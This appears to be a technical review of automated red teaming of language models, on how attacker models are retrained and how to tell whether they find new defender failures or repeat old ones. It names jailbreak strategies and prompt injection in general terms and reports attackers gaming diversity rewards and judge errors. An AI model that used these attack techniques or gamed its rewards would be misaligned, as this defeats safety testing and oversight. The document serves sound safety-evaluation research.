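# Measuring whether retrained red-team attackers find new failures or repeat old ones

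## How a red-team attacker is retrained and what is counted

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before a malicious attacker does. For a language model, this means writing prompts that draw out behaviour its developer has tried to train away, such as giving instructions for a crime, abusing the user, or leaking private data. People wrote these prompts by hand at first, and many still do. The work is slow. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) observes that a typical effort takes dozens to hundreds of annotators, who write prompts over several iterations.

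In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a second language model to write the test prompts. Most later work keeps their three-step procedure. One model, the attacker, writes prompts; the model under test, the defender, answers them; and a classifier, the judge, labels which answers are harmful. The procedure found tens of thousands of offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters.

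Developers now often retrain the attacker round after round, because a changed defender has different weaknesses. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes such a loop for a commercial browser agent. The company trained an attacker to find prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in web pages or emails that the agent reads), trained the agent to ignore them, and shipped the new version to all users. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a more recent industrial example, OpenAI's self-play attacker.

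A retrained attacker usually succeeds more often than its predecessor. It may have found weaknesses that nobody had recorded, or it may have learned to reword a single trick. The success rate, which is the usual measure of progress, rises in either case. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated red teamers "often repeat known attack strategies".

### One round

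*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) runs the full cycle on small open models. The attacker starts with 96 goals from the public benchmark AdvBench, each a harmful behaviour to elicit. It writes 16 prompts for each goal, 1,536 in all. The defender answers every prompt, and the judge, a classifier built for the HarmBench benchmark, marks each answer as a success or a failure for the attacker. An update rule then uses those marks to produce a new version of the attacker, which writes another 1,536 prompts and is updated again.

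Tava ran twelve rounds, training the defender only at the end of each one. For each successful attack in the defender's training set, Tava pairs the harmful answer with a short refusal and trains the defender to prefer the refusal. The set also contains harmless requests for which the preferred response is a normal answer, because a defender trained only on the refusal pairs could learn to refuse everything.

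Perez and colleagues gave their attacker no goal, and it wrote whatever questions drew offensive replies. Giving an attacker goals makes its topics more varied, but it can still repeat the same technique. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on quite different harms that all asked for the same kind of satirical article.

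The defender can also stay frozen while only the attacker trains. A trick that works on a frozen defender keeps working, so the attacker is under no pressure to drop it. *Active Attacks* (2025) instead fine-tunes the defender after each round, which closes the weaknesses already exploited and pushes the attacker towards others. However, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that defender updates delayed the narrowing of the attacks but did not prevent it.

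### Four update rules

**Supervised fine-tuning on successes.** The simplest rule is to train the attacker on prompts that worked so that it writes more like them. Ge and colleagues train their attacker to take an earlier successful prompt as input and produce a similar one, which is likely to share its topic and style. When the new prompt also succeeds, the pair becomes training data for the next round. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a related rule that trains the attacker to prefer prompts that worked over prompts that failed.

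Retraining an attacker to imitate its successful attacks shifts it further towards its most successful strategy with each update. Suppose an attacker uses two strategies equally often, fictional framing, which works 60% of the time, and role-play, which works 30% of the time. Two thirds of its successes then come from fictional framing. If each new attacker reproduces the mix of strategies in the previous attacker's successes, the odds in favour of fictional framing double with every update, reaching sixteen to one after four. The attacker then rarely tries role-play, even though it still works 30% of the time.

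**Reinforcement learning on success alone.** Here the attacker samples prompts, receives a reward for each success, and shifts probability towards the rewarded prompts. Tava's version, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each prompt against the others written for the same goal. With reward $r_i$ equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the training signal is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r},$$

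where $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). If 4 of 16 prompts succeed, each success gets a signal of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The hundredth copy of an old trick earns exactly as much as a trick never seen before.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explain in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* that once training has found a few effective prompts, it reinforces them, and nothing in the objective rewards a search for others. Perez and colleagues had already seen this happen. Their most successful attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the same word, even though they had added the standard penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Hong and colleagues note that a stronger penalty preserves variety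 but also keeps the attacker close to a model that may be poor at attacking.

Tava's second study suggests why the narrowing takes a consistent direction. Attacks closest to earlier successes succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those closest to earlier failures, so a success-only reward favors staying near known successes at every update.

**Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus.** Some methods also reward the attacker for novelty. Hong and colleagues keep every prompt the attacker has written during training and add a bonus when a new prompt differs from them, both in wording (shared runs of words) and in meaning (distance between embeddings, the vectors that represent texts). They also reward randomness in the attacker's output, but note that this is not enough alone, since an attacker can choose at random among a few prompts it has used before. Beutel and colleagues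 let the attacker make several attempts at one goal and reward each for differing from the previous ones.

The bonus rewards any difference its measure detects, so an attacker can earn it by keeping one trick and varying only what the measure picks up. Beutel and colleagues found that the attacker could raise its diversity score by padding prompts with arbitrary text, and they added a length penalty to stop it. If the bonus compares an attempt only with earlier attempts on the same goal, the attacker can also earn it in full by reusing the same few tricks on the next goal. Adding the bonus can also disrupt training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports more varied attacks under one configuration and a complete collapse of training under another.

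**Sampling in proportion to reward.** Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an attacker to find the prompt with the highest reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is instead trained to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so a prompt with half the reward of another still appears half as often. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) trains attackers this way. Its reward multiplies a harmfulness term by a term for natural-sounding text. The harmfulness term is roughly $p^{1/\beta}$, where $p$ is the probability of harm given by a judge and $\beta$ controls how sharply the reward peaks.

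A small $\beta$ makes the attacker strongly favour the highest-scoring prompts. Take two prompts that the judge scores at 0.9 and 0.45. With $\beta = 1$, the harmfulness term favours the first by two to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024 to one, and the attacker behaves much like an ordinary reward maximiser. Lee and colleagues reduce the dependence on $\beta$ by adding a second stage, in which they collect all the high-reward prompts found during the first and fine-tune a fresh copy of the attacker on them with equal weight. The attacker can still repeat itself, because the proportionality applies to prompts rather than weaknesses, so a weakness that a thousand wordings can exploit will take up a thousand times the share of an equally serious weakness that only one wording can exploit.

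A fair comparison of the four rules needs equal budgets and common measures, and comes later.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of attempts that the judge records as successes. If $s_i$ is 1 when attempt $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, then over $N$ attempts

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i .$$

Researchers disagree about what an attempt is. Diao and colleagues divide by the number of prompts. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, divide by the number of goals. Tava reports two figures that make the choice explicit. ASR@1 is the share of goals for which the attacker's first prompt succeeds, and ASR@8 is the share for which at least one of eight prompts does. In general, for $M$ goals and $k$ tries at each,

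$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{g=1}^{M} \max(s_{g,1}, \dots, s_{g,k}).$$

An attacker's success rate per prompt can be much lower than its ASR@8. If it makes eight tries at each of ten goals and succeeds exactly once per goal, its success rate per prompt is 12.5% and its ASR@8 is 100%.

Any ASR also depends on the defender and the judge. In Diao and colleagues' experiments, the initial attacker succeeded with 54.89% of its prompts against the initial defender and with 3.12% against the same defender after three rounds of safety training. The judge matters because the attacker trains on its verdicts. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can score well by exploiting the judge's mistakes rather than a weakness in the defender.

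Even with a perfect judge and a fixed defender, ASR cannot be used to detect repetition, because each attempt counts only as 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. If two attackers each send 200 prompts to the same defender and succeed 100 times, both have an ASR of 50%. But one may have exploited 100 separate failures, meaning weaknesses in the defender, once each, while the other exploited a single failure with 100 different wordings.

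Counting successes by goal does not help much in telling new failures from repeated ones. If one fictional frame gets the defender to comply with each of 25 goals, ASR@1 is 100%, but the attacker may have found only one failure. The gap between ASR@1 and ASR@k is weak evidence of how varied the attacks are. If each try has a 25% chance of success and the tries are independent, ASR@8 would be about 90%, whereas eight near-copies tend to succeed or fail together, which leaves ASR@8 close to 25%. But the gap also shrinks when some goals are easy and others nearly impossible, even if the attacks are varied.

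A rising attack success rate (ASR) is no better evidence of new failures than a high one. In the example of fictional framing and role-play, ASR climbs from 45% in the first round to 58% after four updates, although the attacker has found nothing new and has almost stopped using one of its two original strategies. Beutel and colleagues trained a real attacker by plain reinforcement learning, and it narrowed even more, reaching a success rate of 0.96 with an average diversity of 0.02. Prompting the same base model without that training gave a diversity of 0.24, with almost no successes.

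### Why repeated finds mislead

Safety training is the first place where the difference matters, because the defender learns only from the attacks it is shown. In Tava's set-up, the attacker writes 3,072 prompts per round, and at most 64 successful ones go into the defender's training set. If most successes are rewordings of one trick, most of those 64 will train the defender against the same trick. Some will be recycled attacks, which are successes that exploit a failure already in the archive of earlier rounds. A few rewordings are useful, because a defender that has seen only one wording of a trick may still fail against another. Any more take up places that could have gone to attacks on other failures.

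Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that narrow attacks limited their defender, though they did not isolate the cause. Their attacker collapsed onto a narrow set of framings, and the defender trained against it resisted one standard benchmark well (4.7% of attacks succeeded) but remained weak against a collection of jailbreaks in an unfamiliar style (24.0%). Lee and colleagues came closer to testing this. They fine-tuned copies of one small model on equal numbers of prompts from different attackers. The copy trained on the most varied effective attacks held up best against the other reinforcement-learning attackers, while the other copies could not withstand the varied attacks. This supports the explanation but does not settle it, because some attackers had produced few prompts that worked, so the training sets differed in more than variety.

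The number of successful attacks can also mislead people deciding whether to release a model. OpenAI's 2024 account explains that red-team findings feed into risk assessments and into the evaluations that a developer runs on later models. Two thousand successful attacks that exploit three failures show only that the testers examined three places closely, but a reader of a risk assessment will naturally take the large number as evidence of thorough testing. Hong and colleagues argue that testing needs coverage, because an attacker that misses many of the prompts that would trigger harmful answers has not evaluated the model thoroughly, however many it finds.

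A low count can mislead in the same way. Suppose the developer trains the defender on those two thousand attacks, runs the same attacker again and sees its success rate fall from 80% to 5%. The drop shows only that the defender now resists three tricks. Perez and colleagues wrote that finding nothing is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases", and an attacker that repeats itself tests a very narrow distribution.

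## What counts as a new failure

Anyone counting new failures has to decide when two attacks exploit the same failure, and which earlier attacks a new one must differ from. Comparing the wording of two attacks is not enough to decide whether they exploit the same failure, because successful attacks with no words in common can work for the same reason, and attacks that look almost identical can exploit different weaknesses.

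### Five criteria for sameness

Criteria for a new failure range from weak ones, which compare only the text of two prompts, to a strong one, which depends on what caused the defender to fail.

The weakest test for a new failure treats two attacks as the same only if their text is identical. A program can check this instantly and will almost never count two different failures as one, but it will count an old attack as new if a single comma changes.

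Comparing meanings also removes paraphrases. But a prompt's meaning depends largely on what is requested, while the failure often depends on how the request is presented. Beutel and colleagues' satirical-article attacks, for instance, differ in meaning but share one technique, so this comparison can count repeats of a technique as new failures. It can also count different failures as one. Requests for the same phishing email inside a short story and in a table mean nearly the same thing, but a defender might fail on each for a different reason.

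Comparing attacks by strategy means comparing their techniques and ignoring their topics. The weakness of this method is that someone has to decide how finely to divide techniques. If "fictional framing" is a single strategy, a film script and an invented character's diary count as the same attack, even when the defender refuses to write the script but writes the diary. If each literary form is a separate strategy, almost every attack counts as new.

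Risk categories, such as fraud, weapons or self-harm, group attacks by the harm they elicit. They matter for judging how dangerous a model is, but they are a poor guide to whether a failure is new, because the same trick may work in every category and attacks within a category may use dozens of different tricks. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, ran an automated search over six risk categories. When they removed the requirement to cover the categories, they still reported 44 vulnerabilities and classed 10 of them as novel, but the search reached only two of the six categories.

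The strongest criterion is that two attacks count as the same failure if they exploit the same underlying weakness in the defender. Reading the prompts doesn't reveal that weakness, so applying this criterion requires a test.

### Repair as the test

Two attacks share a failure if a repair that stops one of them, without making the defender refuse requests in general, would also stop the other. In practice, testers usually make the repair by fine-tuning the defender on archived attacks, then replay the new ones.

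This definition matches what a developer needs to know. If the repair for an archived attack also stops a new one, the new attack gives the developer nothing more to fix, however original its wording. The definition also lets developers settle disputes about strategy labels by experiment. For example, if training the defender to refuse the satirical articles for one kind of harm also stops it from writing them for the other kinds, the articles were one failure. Otherwise, there was more than one.

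Software security adopted a similar definition for practical reasons. The CVE Program, which maintains the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, has to decide how many identifiers to issue for a batch of related reports. Its *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed counting vulnerabilities by whether developers could fix them independently rather than by type. Its current rules, *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), still distinguish vulnerabilities by whether they can be fixed independently.

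### Crash counts in software fuzzing

Fuzzing means feeding a program many automatically generated inputs and recording which ones make it crash. Like a red-team attacker, a fuzzer can produce thousands of successes from a handful of faults. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, describes the ideal result of removing duplicates as a set of test cases that each trigger a different bug. Fuzzers approximate this with rules that are quick to compute, and researchers have checked two of those rules against actual bug fixes.

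Klees and colleagues, in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018), started from the repair definition, under which two crashing inputs identify the same bug if one suitably minimal bug fix stops both from crashing the program. They applied this to an old version of cxxfilt, a small programming tool whose developers had since spent years fixing it. They built 812 successive versions of the tool, ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each, and noted which code change stopped each input from crashing it. Nine bug fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs.

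The quick rules gave very different totals. The popular fuzzer AFL counts a crash as unique if the program's execution path contains a step absent from all earlier crashes, or lacks a step that all earlier crashes shared. That rule counted 57,044 unique crashes from the nine bugs, more than 6,300 per bug. Another common rule, stack hashing, takes a fingerprint of the last few function calls before the crash, and it produced 595 fingerprints, or 66 per bug.

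Stack hashing also made the opposite mistake of grouping different bugs together. About 16% of the fingerprints matched crashes from more than one bug. One of the nine bugs had only two inputs that triggered it, and the fingerprints of both also appeared among the crashes of other bugs, so a tester who kept one crash per fingerprint could have missed that bug. A novelty measure for attacks can likewise discard a rare new failure because the prompt resembles a common old one.

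The inflated counts also distorted comparisons between tools. AFLFast, a modified version of AFL, found many more "unique" crashes than the original (p = 10⁻¹⁰). It found only slightly more bugs per run, and that difference fell short of statistical significance (p = 0.066). Researchers who compare two ways of updating an attacker by counting distinct-looking successes could make the same error.

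Klees and colleagues studied a single program and left open whether other programs behave the same way. AFL also judged uniqueness separately within each run, so the pooled total of 6,300 counted a crash several times if several runs found it. The overcount would still be very large if the number of bugs were modestly wrong.

The survey points out that stack hashing assumes similar crashes come from similar bugs, which, as far as its authors knew, nobody had directly tested. Measures of text distance likewise assume that similar prompts exploit similar weaknesses. Some fuzzing researchers have grouped crashes by something closer to their cause. *FuzzerAid* (2022) uses signatures meant to capture the fault itself, and describes earlier work that grouped crashes by how they responded to changes in the program. The equivalent for red teaming would be to change the defender in several ways and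 group attacks that are stopped by the same changes.

### Hard cases

A bug fix in a program changes a few lines that people can read. Klees and colleagues inspected every fix that stopped a crash and split one bulk change into five separate fixes. They also ran the program with extra checks for memory errors, so that an input did not count as fixed merely because the error had stopped causing a visible crash. Fine-tuning a language model changes a great many weights at once, and no one can tell from them what the repair covers.

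A repair can therefore be too narrow or too broad. Suppose a developer trains the defender for many steps on one wording of a fictional-framing attack, and it learns to refuse little beyond that wording. Every paraphrase then survives the repair and counts as a new failure. If the developer instead trains on a thousand attacks set in stories, the defender may learn to refuse anything involving invented characters. That repair would also stop unrelated attacks that happen to contain a character, and the test would count them all as one failure.

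The condition about general refusal excludes only the worst of these broad repairs. Two sets of control prompts help with the rest. The repaired defender should refuse new rewordings of the archived attacks and still answer harmless requests in the same form, such as a request for an ordinary short story. Even when a repair passes both checks, the range of attacks it blocks depends on the training examples and the length of training. A claim that two attacks share a failure therefore applies only to a stated repair procedure, and studies that use different procedures may count failures differently.

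Software security has the same difficulty. Under the CVE Program rules, when a fix is incomplete, the organisation assigning identifiers may treat what remains as a new vulnerability or keep the existing identifier.

Repairing one failure can also stop a second, even if repairing the second wouldn't stop the first. For example, training against a general attack may stop a specialised version of it, even if training against the specialised version leaves the general one working. The test for novelty is whether repairing the archived failures stops the new attack, because the archived failures came first.

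An attack might combine role-play with a request for output in code, and work only because the defender is weak against both. Repairing either weakness would stop it, so it shares a failure with every pure role-play attack and every pure code-output attack, although those two groups share none with each other. Defining sameness by repair therefore does not always sort attacks into separate groups. The CVE rules treat interdependent conditions as one vulnerability, such as a buffer overflow (data written past the end of its allotted memory) that occurs only when an integer overflow occurs. A red team could follow these rules and record the combination once. If the archive already contained either weakness, and repairing that weakness stopped the combined attack, the attack would count as recycled.

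If instead each half of the attack would have worked alone, repairing the role-play weakness does not stop the attack, because it still works through the code-output weakness. The test then reports a new failure, which is correct if the archive holds only role-play attacks and so lacks the code-output weakness.

New combinations of old strategies may be common. *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that new jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training, are not fundamentally new. The project page describes a compact dictionary of reusable skills from which the researchers could reconstruct unseen attacks. If they are right, a list of basic strategies would soon stop growing, while attackers kept finding new combinations that work. The researchers also report that training a defender on diverse combinations of skills made it more robust to unseen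 jailbreaks. Because they trained on combinations, the result does not show whether a defender that had learned to resist each skill separately would also resist two of them together. If it would not, the combination is a new failure by the repair test, even though both skills are old.

**An old attack that works again.** Suppose the defender learns in round 3 to refuse a certain role-play attack, but training on other attacks in round 7 undoes this. The attacker sends the same prompt in round 8 and it succeeds. The attacker has found nothing new, since the repair from round 3 would stop the attack again. But the defender is vulnerable again, so leaving the attack out of the results would be a mistake. Programmers call the return of an old bug a regression, and red teams can count regressions separately from new failures.

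To find regressions, the tester can replay the whole archive against the current defender at the start of each round. The repair test needs the same replay because, if the repaired defender no longer refuses the archived attacks, a new attack that succeeds may show only that the defender has lost the effects of its training.

Some cases will remain doubtful. Under the CVE rules, assigners should use a single identifier when they cannot tell whether two issues can be fixed independently. The same default suits a published count of new red-teaming failures because it keeps claims of progress modest. It is less suitable for choosing training data, because wrongly discarding a rare failure can do more harm than including a duplicate.

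### New compared with what

An attack can be new in relation to the other attacks in its own round or in relation to everything the attacker found before. Let $S_t$ be the set of $n$ successful attacks in round $t$, let $A_{t-1}$ be the archive at the end of the previous round, and let $d(x,y)$ be any measure of distance between two attacks. Within-batch diversity can be the average distance over all pairs in the round,

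$$D_t = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

Cross-round novelty is the share of successes whose nearest archived attack lies beyond a threshold $\tau$,

$$N_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x \in S_t} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\,\min_{a \in A_{t-1}} d(x,a) > \tau\,\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 100 successes lie further than $\tau$ from everything in the archive, $N_t$ is 0.3. The archive plays no part in $D_t$, and $N_t$ involves no comparison between attacks in the same round, so either can be high while the other is low.

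| | Low cross-round novelty | High cross-round novelty |
|---|---|---|
| **High within-batch diversity** | Varied but recycled: the attacker rotates through many old tricks | Varied and new: the attacker finds several tricks missing from the archive |
| **Low within-batch diversity** | Narrow and recycled: the attacker rewords one old trick | Narrow but new: the attacker finds one new trick and rewords it |

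A diversity score is most misleading when an attacker repeats a varied set of old attacks. If an attacker learned twenty very different attacks in the first round and sent the same twenty in every later round, $D_t$ would stay high and constant, while $N_t$ would drop to zero from the second round. Conversely, a hundred wordings of one previously unknown trick give a $D_t$ close to zero, so a developer who ranked rounds by diversity might discard the most useful round.

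Novelty ($N_t$) can reach 100% when the attacker has found only one new failure, because each near-copy of that failure also counts as new. A simple correction is to check the successes one at a time, adding each to the archive before checking the next. Near-copies of the first wording then no longer count as new, although the total can depend a little on the order in which the successes are checked.

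$N_t$ also drifts as the archive grows. Adding attacks to an archive can reduce the distance to the nearest one but never increase it, so an attacker that behaves identically in rounds 2 and 20 will tend to score lower in round 20. Comparing each round with a fixed-size random sample of the archive removes this effect, though the sample will miss some repeats. Researchers comparing two attackers can avoid the problem by measuring both against the same archive.

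The archive is the natural reference for deciding whether another round found anything worth fixing, provided it goes back to the first round. Tava compares attacks only with the successes and failures of the previous iteration. As a measure of novelty, this would miss the repetition of an attacker that alternated between fictional framing and role-play each round, because each batch would look different from the one before it.

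Comparing a trained attacker with its untrained version shows how much variety training has removed. Tava takes the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal and divides it by the untrained attacker's average, using the same goals and sampling settings for both. A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept its original spread, and Tava uses 0.75, a loss of one quarter, as a reference line. The measure includes both successful and failed attacks but excludes very short and very long messages and those in which the attacker refuses. A stable value is evidence against narrowing, but it doesn't show whether the attacks are new. The attacker in the earlier example, which sends the same twenty dissimilar attacks every round, could keep a value near 1 indefinitely.

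Public jailbreaks are a suitable reference for judging whether an automated search finds anything new to the field. Wei and colleagues measured novelty against their starting prompts, patterns from public benchmarks, and known families of attack. Their full method found 47 vulnerabilities, of which 12 were novel. When they dropped the requirement for diverse prompts, the total fell to 39 and the novel count halved to 6. Removing the limit on the number of prompts raised the total to 52 but added only one novel pattern. These figures are rough, because the paper describes novelty both as an expert's rating and as a distance from known prompts, and the main experiments used one model. They still illustrate that the total can be a poor indicator of how many vulnerabilities are novel.

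Whether an attack counts as new can depend on whether it is compared with public attacks or with the developer's archive. If Wei and colleagues repeated their search and found the same 12 patterns, all 12 would be as novel as before compared with public attacks, but none would be new to the archive. An attack that has circulated online for years may also be new to a developer's archive and worth fixing at once.

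*DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training more varied attackers, counted overlap with a public collection of toxic prompts as a merit because it suggested that the attacker's prompts resembled real ones. High overlap can therefore mean that the attacks are realistic or that they are old, and the overlap score alone does not distinguish the two.

### Why the average distance to the archive fails

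The formula for $N_t$ uses the nearest archived attack because an average over the whole archive becomes useless as the archive grows. The curiosity-driven method of Hong and colleagues used such an average when it rewarded novelty of meaning.

Suppose the archive holds 1,000 attacks and the attacker sends an exact copy of one of them. Its similarity to that entry is 1. If its similarity to each of the other 999 is 0.2, the average is

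$$\frac{1 + 999 \times 0.2}{1000} = 0.2008.$$

An attack with a similarity of 0.2 to every entry would average 0.2000, so the average barely distinguishes the copy from it. The nearest-neighbour similarity is 1 for the copy and 0.2 for the other attack. With only ten entries in the archive, the averages would have been 0.28 for the copy and 0.20 for the other attack, so the fault may not show in a short experiment.

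Zhao and colleagues worked out what this does to an attacker during training. Let $\bar d_t$ be the reward for the latest prompt, which is the average of its negative similarity to the $t$ earlier ones. If the attacker now writes a near-copy of that prompt, the near-copy has almost the same similarity to all the earlier prompts, and the only new term in its average is its similarity to the prompt it copies. That term is $-1 + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. The reward changes by about

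$$\Delta \approx \frac{-1 + \varepsilon - \bar d_t}{t+1}.$$

Since $\bar d_t$ lies between −1 and 1, repeating itself lowers the attacker's bonus by at most $(2-\varepsilon)/(t+1)$, or about 0.002 after 1,000 prompts. An attacker that finds one prompt far from all its earlier prompts can therefore keep repeating it and get nearly the full bonus each time. Zhao and colleagues plotted the embeddings of prompts from the earlier method and found that they had drifted mainly in one direction. The reward for new wording did not have this fault, because the standard word-overlap score compares each run of words with its best match among the earlier prompts.

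To fix this, they averaged over only the 16 most similar earlier prompts. Once the attacker has written 16 near-copies, those copies fill the comparison set, and the reward falls almost to its minimum. They also stopped increasing the attacker's reward for drawing out more harmful answers once the average harm score had passed a set threshold, which left it free to pursue variety.

The main experiments trained a small attacker against a frozen copy of the same model, with about half a million prompts per run and three runs for each setting. When both methods had success rates of about 87%, a diversity score based on word overlap rose from 0.570 under the earlier method to 0.746 under the new one, while average embedding distance rose only from 0.360 to 0.378. The advantage was consistent across the measures used and at lower success rates.

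This comparison combines both changes. A narrower one, at a success rate of about 69%, kept the new harm threshold and varied only the number of neighbours. Using 16 neighbours instead of the whole history raised the word-based score from 0.792 to 0.834. The Vendi score of the embeddings, which grows with the effective number of distinct prompts, rose from 0.117 to 0.123, but this difference is smaller than the standard error. The average embedding distance was higher with the whole history, at 0.411 against 0.391, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the whole-history attacker having trained on that average. The mathematical case for nearest neighbours is therefore stronger than the experimental evidence that they made the attacks more varied in meaning.

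The experiment also shows a weakness in $D_t$, which is itself an average. A batch with 50 copies each of two prompts that are a distance of 1 apart has an average pairwise distance of about 0.5, although it contains only two distinct attacks. A score that estimates the number of distinct attacks handles this case better.

Sixteen neighbours may be a good choice for a training reward, but they are too many for detecting a recycled attack. In the archive of 1,000, the exact copy has an average similarity of only 0.25 to its 16 nearest entries, because 15 of them are unrelated. Comparing an attack with only its nearest neighbour is the right way to decide whether it is old.

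Zhao and colleagues measured variety only among each attacker's successful attacks. They found that the attacks in a run became more different from each other, but without an archive from earlier rounds, they could not tell whether a later batch exploited failures that an earlier one had missed.

### Two attackers and one archive

An invented example shows how far the criteria can disagree. An archive holds four attacks, all using fictional framing. Attackers P and Q each return four more, and all eight succeed against the current defender, so both attackers have a 100% attack success rate.

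Attacker P keeps the fictional framing but writes it in entirely new words. Attacker Q keeps most of the archived wording but switches to format transformation, asking for the forbidden content in an unusual form, such as a table or code. The distances in the table run from 0 for identical attacks to 1 for attacks with nothing in common, and the distance listed for an attacker applies to each of its four attacks.

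| Measure against the archive | Attacker P | Attacker Q |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest attack in runs of three words | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Distance to the nearest attack in embeddings | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| New strategies | 0 | 1 |
| New risk categories | 0 | 0 |
| Attacks refused by a defender trained on the archive | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

With a threshold of 0.5 on word distance, P has a cross-round novelty of 100% and Q has zero. With the same threshold on embedding distance, both have zero. P and Q also score the same when compared by risk category. Q scores higher than P only when they are compared by strategy label.

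Suppose the retrained defender still answers harmless requests and refuses fresh rewordings of the archived attacks. It then refuses all four of P's attacks, so P has exploited the archived failure four more times. Three of Q's attacks still work, so Q has found between one and three failures that the archive does not contain. To find out how many, the tester would repair the defender against one of the three attacks and replay the other two. Q's fourth attack is recycled, despite its new strategy label, because the repair for the old attacks stopped it.

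## Measures of wording and meaning: word overlap and embedding distance

Text distances are the easiest evidence of novelty to collect and the most common, because a program can compute them for thousands of attacks without anyone reading the prompts. Some measure how many words two prompts share, and others compare the prompts' embeddings.

### Word overlap

An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words. If $G(x)$ is the set of n-grams in text $x$, the Jaccard distance between two texts is one minus the share of their n-grams that both contain:

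$$d_J(x,y) = 1 - \frac{|G(x) \cap G(y)|}{|G(x) \cup G(y)|}.$$

Take four harmless requests:

- A: Write a story about a locked door.
- B: Write a story about a hidden key.
- C: Compose a tale about a locked door.
- D: List the rivers of France in a table.

A and B each contain six two-word runs. They share four, such as "story about", and have eight distinct runs in total, so their distance is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5. A and C share three of nine, which gives 0.67, and A and D share none, which gives 1. By this measure, A is closer to B, which asks for a different story, than to C, which asks for the same story in other words.

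Self-BLEU measures how repetitive a set of texts is, with higher scores meaning more repetition. It adapts BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many of a translation's n-grams (runs of n words) also occur in a group of reference translations. Self-BLEU scores each text against all the others, then averages the results. The full formula combines several run lengths and penalises short texts, but this example uses only two-word runs. All six of A's runs occur somewhere in the other three requests, so A scores 1. B scores 4/6, C scores 3/6 and D scores 0, and the average is 0.54.

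A gets the maximum score even though the set contains no copy of it, because four of its runs of words appear in B and the other two appear in C. Self-BLEU therefore measures how much wording a set reuses. To find out whether one attack closely copies another, a tester needs the Jaccard distance to the nearest text.

### Embedding distance

An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding. Researchers usually compare embeddings by the angle between them. If $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of $x$, the cosine distance is

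$$d_{\cos}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\phi(y)\|}.$$

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but this example uses two. Suppose an encoder places A at (3, 4), C at (4, 3) and D at (4, −3). The dot product of A and C is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so their similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96 and their distance is 0.04. The distance from A to D is 1, and from C to D it is 0.72.

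The nearest-neighbour distances of the three requests are 0.04 for A, 0.04 for C and 0.72 for D, so A and C are nearly the same. The mean pairwise cosine distance across all three is 0.59, which on its own would suggest a varied set.

The Vendi score estimates how many distinct texts a set contains. It starts from a table $K$ of the similarities between all $n$ texts, with 1 for each text compared with itself. The eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K/n$ add up to 1, and each can be read as the share of the set that lies in one independent direction. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

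$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

For four identical texts, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, the entropy is zero and the score is 1. For four unrelated texts, each eigenvalue is 1/4, the entropy is ln 4 and the score is 4. If the four texts are two unrelated texts and one copy of each, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0, the entropy is ln 2 and the score is 2.

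The earlier batch of 50 copies each of two unrelated prompts looked fairly varied by average distance, but its Vendi score is only 2 out of a possible 100. Some researchers rescale the score. Zhao and colleagues reported values near 0.12, below the minimum of 1, so they presumably divided the score by the number of prompts.

### The first comparisons of attackers

Perez and colleagues used Self-BLEU to compare several ways of producing an attacker from one large model. They first prompted the model to list questions. They then tried adding five of its earlier questions to the prompt, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies, and fine-tuning the model on the successful questions. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with three strengths of penalty for diverging from the starting model. They took 2,598 questions from each attacker to match the size of a comparison set written by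 paid human adversaries. Their version of Self-BLEU takes each question's highest BLEU score against 1,000 questions sampled from the same set.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Three-word runs that are unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Prompting with earlier questions | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
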